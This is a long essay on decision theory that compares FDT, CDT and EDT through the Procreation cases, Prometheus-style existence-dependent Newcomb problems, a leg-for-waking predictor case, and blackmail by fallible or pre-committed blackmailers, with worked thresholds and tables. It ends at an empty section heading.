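Procreation* is a better proposal because it openly changes the father along with the son. Heighn words it in two ways. In *Defending Functional Decision Theory*, the son says that if he were not to procreate, he might well not exist. A CDT son would reject that statement, since he thinks his choice has no effect on his birth. If he did accept it, he would procreate too. In the debate with omnizoid, the son says that he might not exist if his decision theory recommended not procreating. Followers of either theory can accept this,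 so this wording is better. FDT sons then procreate and live miserably, while CDT sons probably never exist, and Heighn concludes that FDT wins.

Both families still need a founder. A founder who knows he is the founder refuses to procreate under FDT, just as he does under CDT, so each family ends with him, childless and content. For the FDT family to continue, its members must be unable to tell which generation they belong to. Schwarz's original case needs the same assumption to withstand the regress. A defender of FDT who dismisses Procreation because the founder had no reason to procreate therefore cannot claim that FDT does better than CDT in Procreation*.

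If nobody can tell his generation, and the founder exists in both families, the two lines turn out as follows:

| | FDT family | CDT family |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | 60 | 100 |
| Founder's son | 60 | Never exists |
| Founder's grandson | 60 | Never exists |
| Number of people who exist | 3 | 1 |
| Total welfare | 180 | 100 |
| Average welfare of those who exist | 60 | 100 |

The FDT family has more people and more total welfare, but the CDT family has the higher average. Heighn's verdict comes from comparing the sons. Comparing the founders gives the opposite verdict, because the CDT founder avoids the misery that the FDT founder brings on himself.

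Either theory can also have the higher total, depending on how long the family line is. If a miserable life is worth 10 and the CDT founder's life is worth 100, three FDT men have a total of 30, and the FDT family needs an eleventh member to exceed the CDT total. CDT has the higher average however long the line is, because a miserable life is worth less than a good one. FDT produces more people whenever its family continues past the founder.

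An FDT agent who cannot tell his place makes a calculation closely related to total welfare. With three equally likely places, he compares m with h/3. Multiplying both by three gives 3m and h, the total welfare of the FDT family and of the CDT family. So although he cares only about his own life, he chooses as if he were maximising his family's total. Someone who instead averaged over the people who exist would always refuse.

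Schwarz suggested a different standard in his reply to artifax. He would compare how well the theories do across many different decision problems, ignoring how the agent came to face each one. By that standard CDT wins even in Procreation*, because the one CDT man who faces the choice gets 100 and every FDT man gets 60. Schwarz admitted that he could not prove his standard was better.

One reader of Heighn's opening post doubted that the extra people should count in FDT's favour at all. The son's own children will be miserable too, and the reader argued that even if they are glad to exist once they do, that does not make it a good idea to create them. Schwarz's story leaves this out because the son cares only about his own life, but it matters a good deal to anyone who judges a decision theory by how many descendants its followers have.

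Someone choosing a theory for a whole family in advance could use any of these measures, depending on what he wanted for the family. Schwarz's son is not in that position. He wants his own life to go well, and he would care about his family's total only if it were evidence of how well his own life would go.

### Whether the son can treat his birth as undecided

A commenter on *Defending Functional Decision Theory* objected to the verdict on Procreation* by saying "you already exist!" The son may not know how many possible versions of him exist, but he knows that he does. The commenter argued that before saying FDT beats CDT here, one must show that the son should care about those other versions. Whether he should may just be a matter of preference, in which case it is unclear what "beats" means.

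Heighn replied that the son's decision procedure runs first in the father, and runs again in the son only if he is born. If it returns "procreate" in the father, he has the son, and it returns "procreate" again in the son. If it returns "refuse" in the father, the son is never born. Heighn therefore argued that the question "Should I procreate?" is slightly misleading, because the person asking it may not exist. He added that if we assume the son does exist, the son has little left to decide, because his father must have procreated and so he will too.

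This last argument would also imply that agents have no decision to make in other cases that FDT's defenders treat as real choices. For example, an agent who faces a perfect predictor and sees a million dollars in a transparent box can work out that she will leave the $1,000 behind. Yudkowsky and Soares think she still has a choice, and that FDT explains why one-boxing is right. The argument also requires father and son to match exactly. In Schwarz's version they only probably match, so the son can exist and still decide not to procreate.

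Counting the runs of the procedure creates a further difficulty for Heighn. The father's run is certain to happen, and he has a good life if he refuses. If neither man can tell whether he is the father or the son, each must consider that this good life might be his. The two places are equally likely, so f is ½. Using the dollar figures from Heighn's post, and ignoring the small chance of a mismatch, refusing is worth $500,000 and procreating is worth $100,000, so under FDT both men would refuse. If they can tell which of them is the father, they have different inputs, and their choices are no longer linked. Heighn could get the intended answer if both men believed they belonged to a line of more than ten generations, but the post describes only two runs.

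Heighn and omnizoid disagreed about whether the earlier run should matter to someone who has already been born. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* argues that once a person exists, he has no reason to care what proportion of similar agents exist. The post gives a related case, in which an agent tends to create people who will cut off their own legs for no benefit. Heighn, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, took this agent to be a predictor and answered that the procedure decides in the predictor's head as well as in the person's, so it decides before the person exists. Omnizoid, in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, replied, "But you only make decisions after you exist," by which time nothing the person does can give him any chance of not existing.

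Both descriptions can be accurate, since the procedure may have run before the son was born even though the son himself decided only afterwards. Heighn gives priority to the procedure on the grounds that asking what to do in a situation is the same as asking what type of agent to be. But in Schwarz's original case, even the question about types seems to favour refusing, because the son's type had no influence on his father. Heighn can answer that a son of that type would have had a father of the same type, but only in Procreation*, where the father has been changed to match the son.

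The commenter who objected that the son already exists called Heighn's position a form of "mixed-upside" updatelessness. *Two Types of Updatelessness* uses this term for problems like counterfactual mugging, where the agent pays $100 and the gain goes to other possible selves, whom she no longer believes in when she pays. Whether the policy looks worthwhile depends entirely on her prior. In "all-upside" cases, an agent who sets aside her present viewpoint increases her own expected utility at the moment of choice. According to the post, a decision theory can handle all-upside cases without accepting the mixed-upside ones.

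The son's choice is the same kind of case as counterfactual mugging. Procreating lowers his utility by 40, and the benefit is having been born at all, which he keeps even if he refuses. So a defender of FDT could give up its verdict in both versions of Procreation and still set aside the agent's present viewpoint where doing so raises the agent's own expected utility. She would need a principled way to separate the two kinds of case, and she would probably have to reject paying in counterfactual mugging.

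Another commenter, replying to *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, thought the two sides differed mainly in what they valued. FDT agents, as people usually describe them, value all copies of themselves equally, whereas CDT agents care only about the copy they find themselves to be. Wei Dai called this a fair point but added the correction that an updateless agent can value some copies more than others, as long as the weights stay fixed whatever the agent observes. Dai also thought that humans seem to care especially about the person they find themselves to be, and that what to do about this is a big open problem.

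In the three-generation line, a man who gave every member equal weight would compare a total of 180 with 100 and procreate. A man who cared only about the person he found himself to be would compare 60 with 100 and refuse. Schwarz's son sounds much more like the second man. If FDT can recommend procreating only by treating him like the first, it is replacing his preferences with different ones.

Another commenter denied that FDT does this. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent who doesn't care about her twin's sentence still cooperates, because her twin's choice affects how long she spends in prison. The comparison partly holds, since the father's choice did affect the son. But the son, unlike the agent in the dilemma, already knows what the other person chose.

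## Choices on which one's own existence depends

In Procreation, the son's birth depended on his father's reasoning, so much of the argument was about whether the father could have reasoned as the son does. Critics of FDT have described several cases that avoid this difficulty, because a predictor decides whether an agent will exist by examining the agent herself. These cases closely resemble the transparent boxes problem, with the agent's life in place of the million dollars, but existence differs from money in a few important ways.

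### A creator who wants one-boxers

HonoreDB described such a case on the forum LessWrong in *You're in Newcomb's Box* (2011). An agent stands in front of two boxes, each holding $100, and may take both or only box B. A trustworthy being called Omega tells her that a god, Prometheus, created her. Prometheus had a large set of blueprints for human embryos. He created the people he expected to take only box B and filed away the blueprints of those he expected to take both. His foresight was very good but not perfect.

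Taking both boxes gets her $200 instead of $100, and she exists either way. HonoreDB gives no figure for Prometheus's accuracy, so suppose it is 99%. Let V be the dollar value she places on existing, apart from the money in the boxes, and count never existing as 0. An FDT agent then values "one box" at 0.99 × (V + $100) and "two boxes" at 0.01 × (V + $200). If V is $1,000,000, these values are $990,099 and $10,002, so she takes one box and gives up the extra $100. The figures are almost the same as in the transparent boxes problem.

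One commenter refused to one-box with transparent boxes because it seemed to require a commitment to take box B even after seeing that it was empty. Another pointed out that this objection doesn't apply to the Prometheus problem, since nobody ever finds that she doesn't exist. In that respect, one-boxing should be easier in the Prometheus problem than with transparent boxes.

A third commenter, ArisKatsaris, proposed a harsher case in which Prometheus creates only people he expects to choose horrible self-mutilation over a million dollars. ArisKatsaris would take the million. If Prometheus is right 99.99% of the time, about ten thousand people will mutilate themselves for each one who takes the money, but, ArisKatsaris wrote, "I already know I'm like me, and I'm the one I'm concerned about." An FDT agent can't start from that knowledge, because she is deciding which of the two types she belongs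 to.

### Evolution as the creator

HonoreDB's second creator is evolution, since people exist because their ancestors reproduced. HonoreDB argues that if box B is full because the agent is going to take only that box, then in the same sense she exists because she is going to have many children. She should therefore try to have as many descendants as possible, even by cheating or murder, or at least weigh such acts against a lower chance of having existed. HonoreDB did not want anyone to act on this argument and asked readers to refute it.

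One of them replied that the case is really the smoking lesion problem. Resisting one's evolved drives corresponds to smoking, and the genes that make people resist them correspond to the lesion. Those genes lower the chance of being born, but a person who has been born does not lower it further by resisting. FDT gives the same result, because natural selection, like the lesion, does not model anyone's reasoning.

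HonoreDB doubted that this mattered, and would still one-box if the "predictor" merely found the past player most like the agent and filled box B if that player had one-boxed. A commenter replied that if a child has a 95% chance of choosing as her parents did, her one-boxing would normally be good evidence that they one-boxed too. But in the evolution case she exists, so she already knows that they did, and she can take both boxes. HonoreDB objected that the same logic would have her take both boxes in any transparent version of Newcomb's problem. That objection is correct, so nobody who follows FDT can use the commenter's argument.

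An FDT agent has a better answer, which is that the past player's choice has to come from the same procedure as hers, not just from someone who resembles her. Few of anyone's ancestors used a decision theory to decide how many children to have. Another commenter proposed a gene that affects decisions about reproduction as the connection. If the gene makes its carriers decline to have children, the agent's ancestors would have declined too. This would work only if the gene were the whole decision procedure, rather than one influence on what the agent decides. If an ancestor did run her procedure on the same choice, the problem is Procreation. A commenter on the 2011 post had already suggested that a person might be in a Newcomb-like situation with her parents, though not with evolution.

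### Waking up at the cost of a leg

Bentham's Bulldog has a case that FDT's defenders can't dismiss in this way, because the predictor does simulate the agent. Everyone falls into a deep sleep. The predictor works out, with 99.9% accuracy, whether the agent would painfully cut off her leg for no benefit thirty years after waking. He wakes her if he expects her to cut, and otherwise leaves her asleep. She woke thirty years ago, and waking was very good for her. Should she now cut off her leg?

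Let W be what waking is worth to her, L what losing the leg would cost her, and 0 the value of never waking. FDT compares:

- **Cut:** 0.999 × (W − L)
- **Refuse:** 0.001 × W

Cutting is better when 0.999L is less than 0.998W, or roughly when L is less than 0.999W. FDT therefore tells her to cut unless losing the leg would cost her nearly everything that waking was worth. If W is 100 and L is 20, a thousand people of each type would fare as follows:

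| | Would cut | Would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Number who wake | 999 | 1 |
| Value to each person who wakes | 80 | 100 |
| Average over all 1,000 | 79.92 | 0.1 |

FDT's defenders can point to the bottom row, and its critics to the row above it. Bentham's Bulldog calls FDT's advice crazy because the probability that the agent is awake is already 100% when she chooses.

Unlike Schwarz's son, this agent owes her good fortune to her own disposition. An engineer who could choose how the sleeper reasons would make her someone who cuts. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that such dispositions can be useful, but denies that their usefulness makes cutting rational.

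The case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, with the predictor in place of the driver and the leg in place of the $1,000. But the hitchhiker gives up only a thousandth of what her rescue was worth. If the predictor had asked for a pinprick instead of a leg, FDT's advice would sound much less crazy. The driver also benefits from being paid, whereas nobody gains anything from the leg. Many people who think the hitchhiker should pay may simply feel that she owes the driver something. Someone who would pay the driver only out of gratitude can consistently keep her leg, but not if she would pay for FDT's reasons.

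The leg case is the transparent boxes problem with higher stakes. Strictly speaking, the sleeper's existence doesn't depend on her choice, since she exists whether or not she wakes.

### What is already settled

The critics' reasoning about the leg can be set out in steps:

1. I am awake, and I know it.
2. Nothing I can do now will change whether I woke.
3. If nothing I can do will change something, it should not affect my choice.
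4. Leaving aside whether I woke, I am better off with my leg.
5. So I should keep my leg.

The argument works equally well with "I exist" or "box B is full" in place of "I am awake". Schwarz relies on the third premise when he says that avoiding blackmail "isn't on the table" for a man who is being blackmailed.

Premises 1 and 4 are part of the story. A defender of FDT could challenge premise 1 by suggesting that the agent might be the predictor's simulation, but that is a separate reply. Otherwise she must reject premise 2 or premise 3, depending on what "change" means. If it means "cause to be different", premise 2 is true and she must reject premise 3, because she thinks an agent should also consider what depends on the agent's decision procedure. If "change" also covers that dependence, she can accept premise 3 but must reject premise 2, since the predictor ran the agent's procedure before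 deciding whether to wake the agent. An EDT agent would also reject premise 3 in its causal sense, because she one-boxes in the ordinary Newcomb problem. She still keeps her leg, because she would learn nothing new about whether she woke by cutting it off.

Soares argues for the defender's position in MIRI's questions and answers, saying that an agent should not always accept a description of her situation as fixed, because her own decision procedure may help determine whether the description can be true. In one of his examples, an agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit her brain and make her do the opposite of what she would normally do, in which case she will need $1,000 of hospital care. The problem also stipulates that she knows she will take the $100 if and only if the ray hits her. An EDT agent takes the $1, because taking the $100 would mean a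 net loss of $900. A CDT or FDT agent takes the $100, which shows that the stipulation was false. Soares thinks the purpose of a decision theory is to make bad futures impossible, or at least very unlikely.

Soares extends this to predictors. To work out what an agent would do, a predictor has to imagine her in situations that may never arise. If she would act in a way that contradicts the imagined situation, the predictor learns that it can't arise and treats her accordingly. As Soares puts it, "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked, which is sufficient." In the leg case, refusing can't put the agent back to sleep, but a procedure that returned "refuse" would very probably have kept her asleep.

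Soares's reasoning suits XOR Blackmail better than the case of the woman with the leg. An agent who refuses to pay in XOR Blackmail stops an unwelcome letter from reaching her when her house is sound. The woman is already in the situation she wants, but the reasoning implies that she should give up a leg for it. Refusing would not produce a contradiction either, because the predictor makes mistakes, and one refuser in a thousand wakes up and keeps both legs. Such a refuser was unlikely to wake, but only according to probabilities that ignore the fact that she did. A critic will ask why she should still use those probabilities.

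Soares's argument is stronger if the predictor is perfect. An agent who is awake is then certain to cut off her leg, so a critic who says she could keep it is describing something that can't happen. Bentham's Bulldog avoids this objection by making the predictor slightly unreliable.

### Problems that began before the agent did

Soares's anonymous correspondent offers a version of the critics' argument, that FDT may be best beforehand, but an agent who cares about her own life from now on should do whatever is best for her given what she now knows, as CDT advises. Soares replies that anyone who can bind herself should commit today to following FDT in every problem that begins in her future. A CDT agent would agree. If she knew about the predictor before falling asleep and could make a binding promise to cut off her leg, she would make it.

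Soares has also committed himself to following FDT in problems that began in his past. He concedes that no argument could persuade a true CDT agent to do the same, and he appeals instead to people who have not yet decided which theory is right.

Prometheus always makes his choice before the agent exists, so she never has an opportunity to commit herself. This rules out one of the more appealing defenses of FDT. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes FDT's odd verdicts as "cooperating with your past self". The woman with the leg has a past self who would have wanted her to cut, but Prometheus's agent has no past self from before the choice to cooperate with. One commenter on HonoreDB's post suggested that a consistent agent should do what she would have committed to doing if she had been given the option before she existed, but there was no past self at that time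 to want anything from her.

DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, sees no independent reason to evaluate whether an agent wins from any perspective except the one she has when she chooses. This view is controversial when the other perspective belongs to a real earlier self, who may have made plans and relied on them, but it is much harder to reject when the earlier self is imaginary. A defender of one-boxing for Prometheus can still appeal to subjunctive dependence, but she can't make one-boxing more acceptable by comparing it to keeping a promise.

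### Whether to condition on existing

Conditioning on a fact means ruling out the possibilities in which it is false and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. An agent who conditions on her existence before comparing her options will take both of Prometheus's boxes, because she has ruled out the possibilities in which he never created her.

Philosophers disagree about what a person should infer from her own existence. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* lists three rules. The first favours a possible world in proportion to the number of observations like hers in it. The second favours it in proportion to the share of its observations that are like hers. The third only rules out worlds in which nobody makes such observations. The choice of rule matters when worlds contain different numbers of people, but not to Prometheus's agent, because all three rules give a probability of zero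 to a world in which nobody has her evidence.

One commenter on HonoreDB's post thought it dangerous to condition on one's own existence. A person who was never created can't make the opposite adjustment, so the adjustments "can't possibly make sense in aggregate." This is unconvincing as an objection to believing that one exists, because everybody who concludes that she exists is right, and people who were never created can't conclude anything. The trouble comes from acting on the belief. Prometheus uses a blueprint to work out what the person it describes would do if she were certain that she existed. If that certainty would lead her to take both boxes, he will probably not create her. So an FDT agent believes that she exists but sets that belief aside when she compares outputs, as she does when she sees two full boxes.

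Conditioning on one's own existence can also cause errors unrelated to FDT. Suppose a distant harvest is equally likely to succeed or fail. A predictor knows which will happen, and will create an agent only if either the harvest will succeed and she will pay $1,000, or it will fail and she will refuse. She cares a great deal about the harvest. If she conditions on existing separately under each supposition, then she is certain of a good harvest when she supposes that she pays, and certain of a bad one when she supposes that she refuses. She therefore pays, even though paying has no effect on the harvest. This is XOR Blackmail with her creation in place of the letter, and she makes the same mistake as the EDT agent. A CDT agent uses the same probability for the harvest under both options, and refuses. So the critics can keep the verdict they want about Prometheus, provided that they condition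 once, before considering any option.

A defender of FDT might compromise by having an agent condition on her existence but on nothing else she observes. She would then take both boxes from Prometheus but still leave the $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. One of HonoreDB's commenters reached this position from UDT. He reasoned that an agent should choose what is best for all the copies of her who face the decision, and that people Prometheus never created don't face it. He later worried that he had misunderstood UDT, because his version seemed to recommend two-boxing in Newcomb's problem as well. The worry is clearest when the boxes are transparent. If only those who face the decision count, an agent who sees two full boxes can ignore everyone who sees an empty one. The compromise therefore needs a reason to ignore people who were never created but not people who see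 an empty box.

### Whether existing is better than never existing

An agent who finds box B empty is worse off than she might have been, but it is less clear that anyone is worse off because Prometheus filed her blueprint away. The philosopher John Broome argues that existing can't be better for a person than never existing. If it were, never existing would have been worse for that person, but there would have been no person for it to be worse for.

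Derek Parfit accepted part of this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he thought that causing someone to exist can be good for her without being better for her than the alternative. Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz go further in *The Value of Existence* (2015). They hold that existing can be better for a person who exists than never existing, in the sense that someone who cared only about her, such as a guardian angel, ought to prefer it for her sake. It doesn't follow that if she had never existed, that would have been worse for her, since the comparison can be about her only if she exists. Their view suits FDT well, because the agent making the comparison exists.

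But FDT does not strictly require any of these views. It uses an agent's preferences, and people have preferences about many things that are neither better nor worse for them, such as what happens to their grandchildren after they die. HonoreDB just rates a universe higher if it contains HonoreDB.

FDT does need a number for how much a life is worth compared with never existing. In most decisions, adding the same amount to the utility of every life the agent might lead makes no difference, but it matters a great deal when one possibility is no life at all, whose utility stays at 0. When the two lives possible for Schwarz's son were worth 60 and 100, under FDT he should procreate only if he was more than 40% confident of the link with his father. If they are worth 960 and 1,000 instead, the difference is still 40, but the threshold falls to 4%. The son's ordinary choices between better and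 worse lives would not reveal which pair of numbers is right.

Some people have no such number. HonoreDB mentions readers who would hate to cease existing but wouldn't mind never having existed. These people plausibly have preferences among the lives they might lead but no preference between those lives and never existing. This differs from ordinary indifference, because if never existing were exactly as good to them as a life plus $100, it would have to be worse than the same life plus $200, assuming they like money. Without a preference between existing and never existing, FDT can't calculate an expected utility for them when Prometheus offers his boxes. The natural solution is to compare only the outcomes in which they exist, and then they should take both boxes. The woman with the leg can't exclude an outcome this way, because the predictor would have left a real person asleep.

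## Refusing a blackmailer who has already made the threat

Prometheus and the predictor in the leg case reward people for what they would do. Likewise, a blackmailer who can predict his targets leaves alone those he expects to refuse, so an agent who would refuse has an advantage over one who would pay. The case becomes awkward for FDT if he threatens the refuser anyway.

In Schwarz's example, Donald has committed an indiscretion and Stormy has found out. If she demands hush money and he exposes her as a blackmailer, his secret comes out too and both suffer. Donald therefore does better to pay, and because Stormy knows this, she has good reason to blackmail him. If she knew that he would refuse whatever the consequences, she would not blackmail him. Philosophers have usually taken such stories to show that irrationality can be an advantage, but Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that refusing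 is rational.

In Schwarz's sharper version, a secret would ruin the agent if it came out, and she can keep it quiet with a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. The blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting how people will react, but not infallible, so even someone who would firmly refuse could be blackmailed. The agent is also certain that nothing similar will ever happen to her again, so refusing can't deter future blackmailers. CDT and EDT agents pay because paying keeps the secret quiet, and only FDT recommends refusing. In XOR Blackmail, CDT agents refused along with FDT agents because paying had no effect on the termites.

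### How accurate the blackmailer has to be

Suppose the blackmailer threatens people if and only if he predicts that they will pay, and that he predicts correctly with probability a, whichever they would do. Let d be his demand and L the loss from exposure. If the agent's procedure returns "pay", he foresees this with probability a and collects d, so her expected loss is a × d. If it returns "refuse", he threatens her only by mistake, and her expected loss is (1 − a) × L. FDT recommends refusing when (1 − a) × L is less than a × d, or equivalently when:

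a > L / (L + d)

If paying costs 1 and exposure costs 9, an agent following FDT refuses only when the blackmailer's accuracy is above 0.9. If the demand is $1 and exposure costs $100,000, the threshold is about 0.99999, so the agent refuses only if the blackmailer misjudges no more than about one person in 100,000. If the blackmailer were 99% accurate, like the predictor in Newcomb's problem, the agent would pay the dollar.

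Schwarz's original explanation of the verdict was therefore too quick. He wrote that FDT forbids paying because, if you were someone who doesn't pay, "you likely wouldn't have been blackmailed". But when the penalty for refusing a $1 demand is ruin, FDT forbids paying only if being someone who refuses makes blackmail extremely unlikely.

James, the commenter who also objected to Procreation, made this point in 2022 about a different kind of error, in which a blackmailer threatens everyone without predicting how they will respond. Suppose a share e of blackmailers do this and the rest predict perfectly. Someone who would pay is threatened by both kinds and loses d for certain. Someone who would refuse is threatened only by those who threaten everyone, so her expected loss is e × L. Refusing a $1 demand is then better only if e × L is below $1.

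With a loss of $100,000 from exposure, the two models give these thresholds:

| Demand | FDT refuses if accuracy is above | FDT refuses if the indiscriminate share is below |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 99.999% | 0.001% |
| $1,000 | 99.01% | 1% |
| $10,000 | 90.9% | 10% |
| $99,000 | 50.25% | 99% |

James thought one should probably refuse to pay $99,000 to avoid a $100,000 loss, but should probably pay $1 to avoid it. FDT implies the same for most blackmailers people are likely to meet.

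Both models depend on how often refusers receive threats compared with payers. FDT recommends refusing when that ratio is below d/L, where d is the demand and L is the loss from exposure. If a blackmailer threatens one payer in a million and one refuser in a billion, threats are rare, but the ratio is still one in a thousand. An FDT agent would therefore pay him any demand smaller than a thousandth of her loss from exposure.

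This also matters for omnizoid's more extreme version of the case, which Heighn answered. A blackmailer threatens one person a year, and the chance that his victim is someone who wouldn't give in is one in a googol (1 followed by a hundred zeros). Heighn takes this to mean that the blackmailer runs each person's decision procedure and errs once in a googol times. On that reading, if exposure costs $1,000,000, refusing a $1 demand is easily the better output. But Heighn notices that the description also fits a blackmailer who threatens everyone in a world where almost nobody refuses, and concedes that FDT would pay him. The proportion of refusers among a blackmailer's victims is poor evidence of his accuracy. If one person in a thousand would refuse and he chooses victims at random, about 99.9% of them will be payers, even though refusers are as likely to be threatened as anyone else.

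Schwarz accepted that FDT may recommend paying the dollar, depending on how the blackmailer errs. He replied that FDT would still recommend refusing some possible blackmailer who is fallible but reliable enough, and he asked James where the major mistake was supposed to be. Schwarz is right that his case survives, since an error rate of one in a million is low enough for FDT to recommend refusing if exposure costs $100,000. But the correction weakens the appeal to intuition, because readers who find it insane to refuse are probably imagining a human blackmailer, and FDT recommends paying him.

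### What a refuser gains

Suppose a blackmailer predicts whether people will pay and is wrong once in a million times. Out of a million people who would pay and a million who would refuse, he threatens 999,999 payers, who lose $1 each, and one refuser, who loses $100,000. The refusers lose an average of ten cents, and the payers lose almost exactly a dollar. A defender of FDT can say that refusers do better on average, and a critic can say that among the people he threatens, payers do better by $99,999.

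The average advantage that a defender of FDT can cite for refusing is only ninety cents here. It can never exceed the blackmailer's demand, because an agent who always pays loses no more than that. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the same kind of argument credits FDT agents with an advantage of nearly a million dollars, which makes giving up $1,000 look reasonable. An average advantage of ninety cents is a much weaker justification for accepting ruin.

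FDT's advice looks better when the demand is larger. If a blackmailer with 99% accuracy asks for $99,000, refusers lose $1,000 on average and payers lose $98,010. A CDT agent still pays once threatened, because $99,000 is less than the $100,000 she would lose by refusing. Many people who would readily pay a $1 demand will feel that she is foolish, or at least that they would rather not be like her.

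Schwarz holds that none of these averages bear on what the agent should do now that she has been threatened. The forum user dxu had argued in a reply that the outcome can depend on what one would do in situations that never arise, and that the person facing the threat may be merely hypothetical. When asked about this reply in 2020, Schwarz answered that the circumstances leading up to a choice are generally irrelevant to which option is right. He understood that FDT denies this but couldn't find an argument for denying it.

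The commenter Artifax thought it logically impossible for an FDT agent to be ruined by refusing, because an infallible blackmailer never threatens someone who would refuse. But Schwarz's blackmailer, like the predictor in the leg case, makes mistakes. Artifax's fallback was that he rarely threatens refusers, which is again an argument about average outcomes.

The critic has a sharper complaint in the model with indiscriminate blackmailers. The other blackmailers in that model never err, so a refuser who receives a threat can infer that it came from a man who threatens everyone. Her willingness to refuse could never have deterred him. Under FDT she still refuses, because she compares the two outputs across all the blackmailers she might have met, without using what she could infer from the threat and her refusal together.

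An FDT agent may refuse an indiscriminate blackmailer if she can't identify him as one, but she pays if she can recognise him before deciding. Suppose he pushes a printed circular with his demand through every letterbox in the street. The input to her procedure is now "threatened by circular", and refusing on that input deters nobody, so FDT tells her to pay.

### Pride and revenge

Schwarz doesn't deny that it helps to be known as someone who refuses, or that evolution may have favoured such people. He thinks people can be made this way by changing what they want, without changing decision theory. If Donald is so proud that he prefers ruining both himself and Stormy to giving in, he should refuse under CDT. Schwarz observes that CDT agents with a vengeful streak, like FDT agents, rarely face blackmail. He recommends Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* and Simon Blackburn's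 *Ruling Passions* for fuller versions of the idea.

Pride has to be very strong to make an agent refuse small demands. Suppose exposure costs her L, the blackmailer demands d, and she values defying him at v. Refusing then costs her L − v, so she refuses when v is greater than L − d. If exposure costs $100,000 and her pride is worth $5,000, she refuses any demand above $95,000 and pays anything less, so a blackmailer who knows her well will ask for $94,000. To refuse a demand for $1, she has to value defiance at more than $99,999. If a blackmailer misjudges someone this proud, her secret comes out, as the FDT agent's does. But she prefers that outcome to having paid, whereas the FDT agent gets nothing from defying him and wishes she had never met him.

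James objected that adding things to an agent's utility function in this way abandons the distinction between goals and strategies. If a theory gives bad advice to someone who wants only money, its good advice to someone with different goals is no defence. With enough freedom to adjust the goals, almost any decision theory could pass any test.

Schwarz thinks that a selfish Donald should pay, so he isn't offering pride as a solution to a selfish agent's problem. If he were, the objection would be decisive. He is answering people who infer from the success of refusers that refusing must be rational for everyone. To answer them, he only needs to show that CDT agents with different desires also succeed.

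Both designs have drawbacks. The proud agent refuses every blackmailer, including the one with the circulars, even though paying that one would leave her better off financially. Pride also won't make her one-box in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz admits this, but thinks such problems practically never arise in a world like ours. The advantages of pride are that people already have it and that it doesn't require anyone to suppose that a mathematical function returns something it doesn't return.

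### When the blackmailer commits himself first

Refusing deters a blackmailer only if he adjusts to what his target would do. He might instead decide to threaten everyone and carry out every threat, whatever it costs him. Suppose that he demands $1,000, that exposure would cost the target $100,000, and that exposing her would cost him $10,000, perhaps because the police would then catch him. Each of them can adopt one of two policies, and he can tell perfectly which she has adopted. Her result comes first in each pair:

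| | He threatens only payers | He threatens everyone |
|---|---|---|
| She pays | −$1,000, +$1,000 | −$1,000, +$1,000 |
| She refuses | $0, $0 | −$100,000, −$10,000 |

If the target's policy of refusing is fixed, the blackmailer does best to leave her alone. If his policy of threatening everyone is fixed, she does best to pay. In both outcomes, neither could gain by changing policy while the other's stayed the same, and each prefers the outcome in which the other gives way.

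Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, discusses agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care whether their present options result from somebody's earlier malice. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards because they give in to credible threats. Each therefore wants to commit before the other does, like a driver in a game of Chicken who throws her steering wheel out of the window, but if both drivers do this at once, they crash.

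An agent gives way to the commitments she has learned about by the time she makes her own, so who counts as "first" depends on who works out the other's policy before settling on a policy, not on who commits earlier in time. Kokotajlo adds that becoming updateless amounts to making a great many commitments at once, which gives agents a reason to do it before they have thought very carefully. In his example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullying severely, but they have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying, and years later they end up at war. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless, and is now glad that he was unable to bind himself to it.

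Whether FDT recommends refusing depends on whether the blackmailer's policy depends on the agent's. She should refuse if he chose his policy by predicting hers, and pay if he would have threatened her whatever her procedure returned. The case is harder if he now threatens everyone but came to do so because he expected people to pay.

In *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, Samin would refuse the blackmailer. In the discussion below that post, Samin distinguishes a natural boulder rolling towards an agent from one that someone made to influence her. An agent who follows FDT or a similar theory gets out of the way of the natural boulder, because her choice has no effect on how many boulders roll, but she doesn't move for a boulder made to influence her. In the terms used here, the blackmailer made his commitment in response to what procedures like hers return, and he wouldn't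 have made it if they returned "refuse".

This seems to be the right way to apply FDT, but it requires the agent to know the blackmailer's history. One reader pointed out that blackmailers would have an incentive to make themselves look like part of nature. Another raised the more basic problem that the target and the blackmailer each have reason to adopt a policy that ignores the other's, so that the other will back down. Under FDT, each should refuse to adjust if the other is adjusting, but that doesn't determine which of them adjusts. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), which is about superintelligent AI, originally proposed that each side avoid simulating the other until it has committed. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument.

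Samin's main proposal is that the target refuse only some of the time. It adapts a rule of Yudkowsky's for dividing money. Someone offered $4 out of $10, when $5 would be fair, accepts with a probability just under 5/6, so the person who proposed keeping $6 can expect slightly less than $5. In the example above, if the target pays with probability p, the blackmailer expects to gain $1,000 × p and lose $10,000 × (1 − p), so he loses on average if p is below 10/11. She could therefore pay nine times out of ten and he would still have no reason to threaten her. If he threatened her by mistake, her expected loss would be $10,900, far less than the $100,000 she would lose if she always refused.

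If the blackmailer demands $1 and exposing her would still cost him $10,000, she can make blackmailing her unprofitable by refusing slightly more than one in ten thousand threats. A mistaken threat would then cost her about $11 on average. Of the policies that deter him, this one does her the least harm when he threatens her by mistake. An FDT agent who could randomise, and who faced a blackmailer interested only in profit, would therefore almost always pay the dollar.

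Schwarz could restore his case by supposing a blackmailer who loses nothing by exposing people. Such a blackmailer would threaten anyone who might pay, and only certain refusal could deter him. Even with the original blackmailer, an agent whose random number comes up "refuse" must accept ruin when she could pay a dollar instead. Samin's proposal makes this outcome rare but no easier to justify. Readers also asked whether anyone could derive these results from a formal version of the theory, and nobody in the discussion did so.

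### Parfit's coconut

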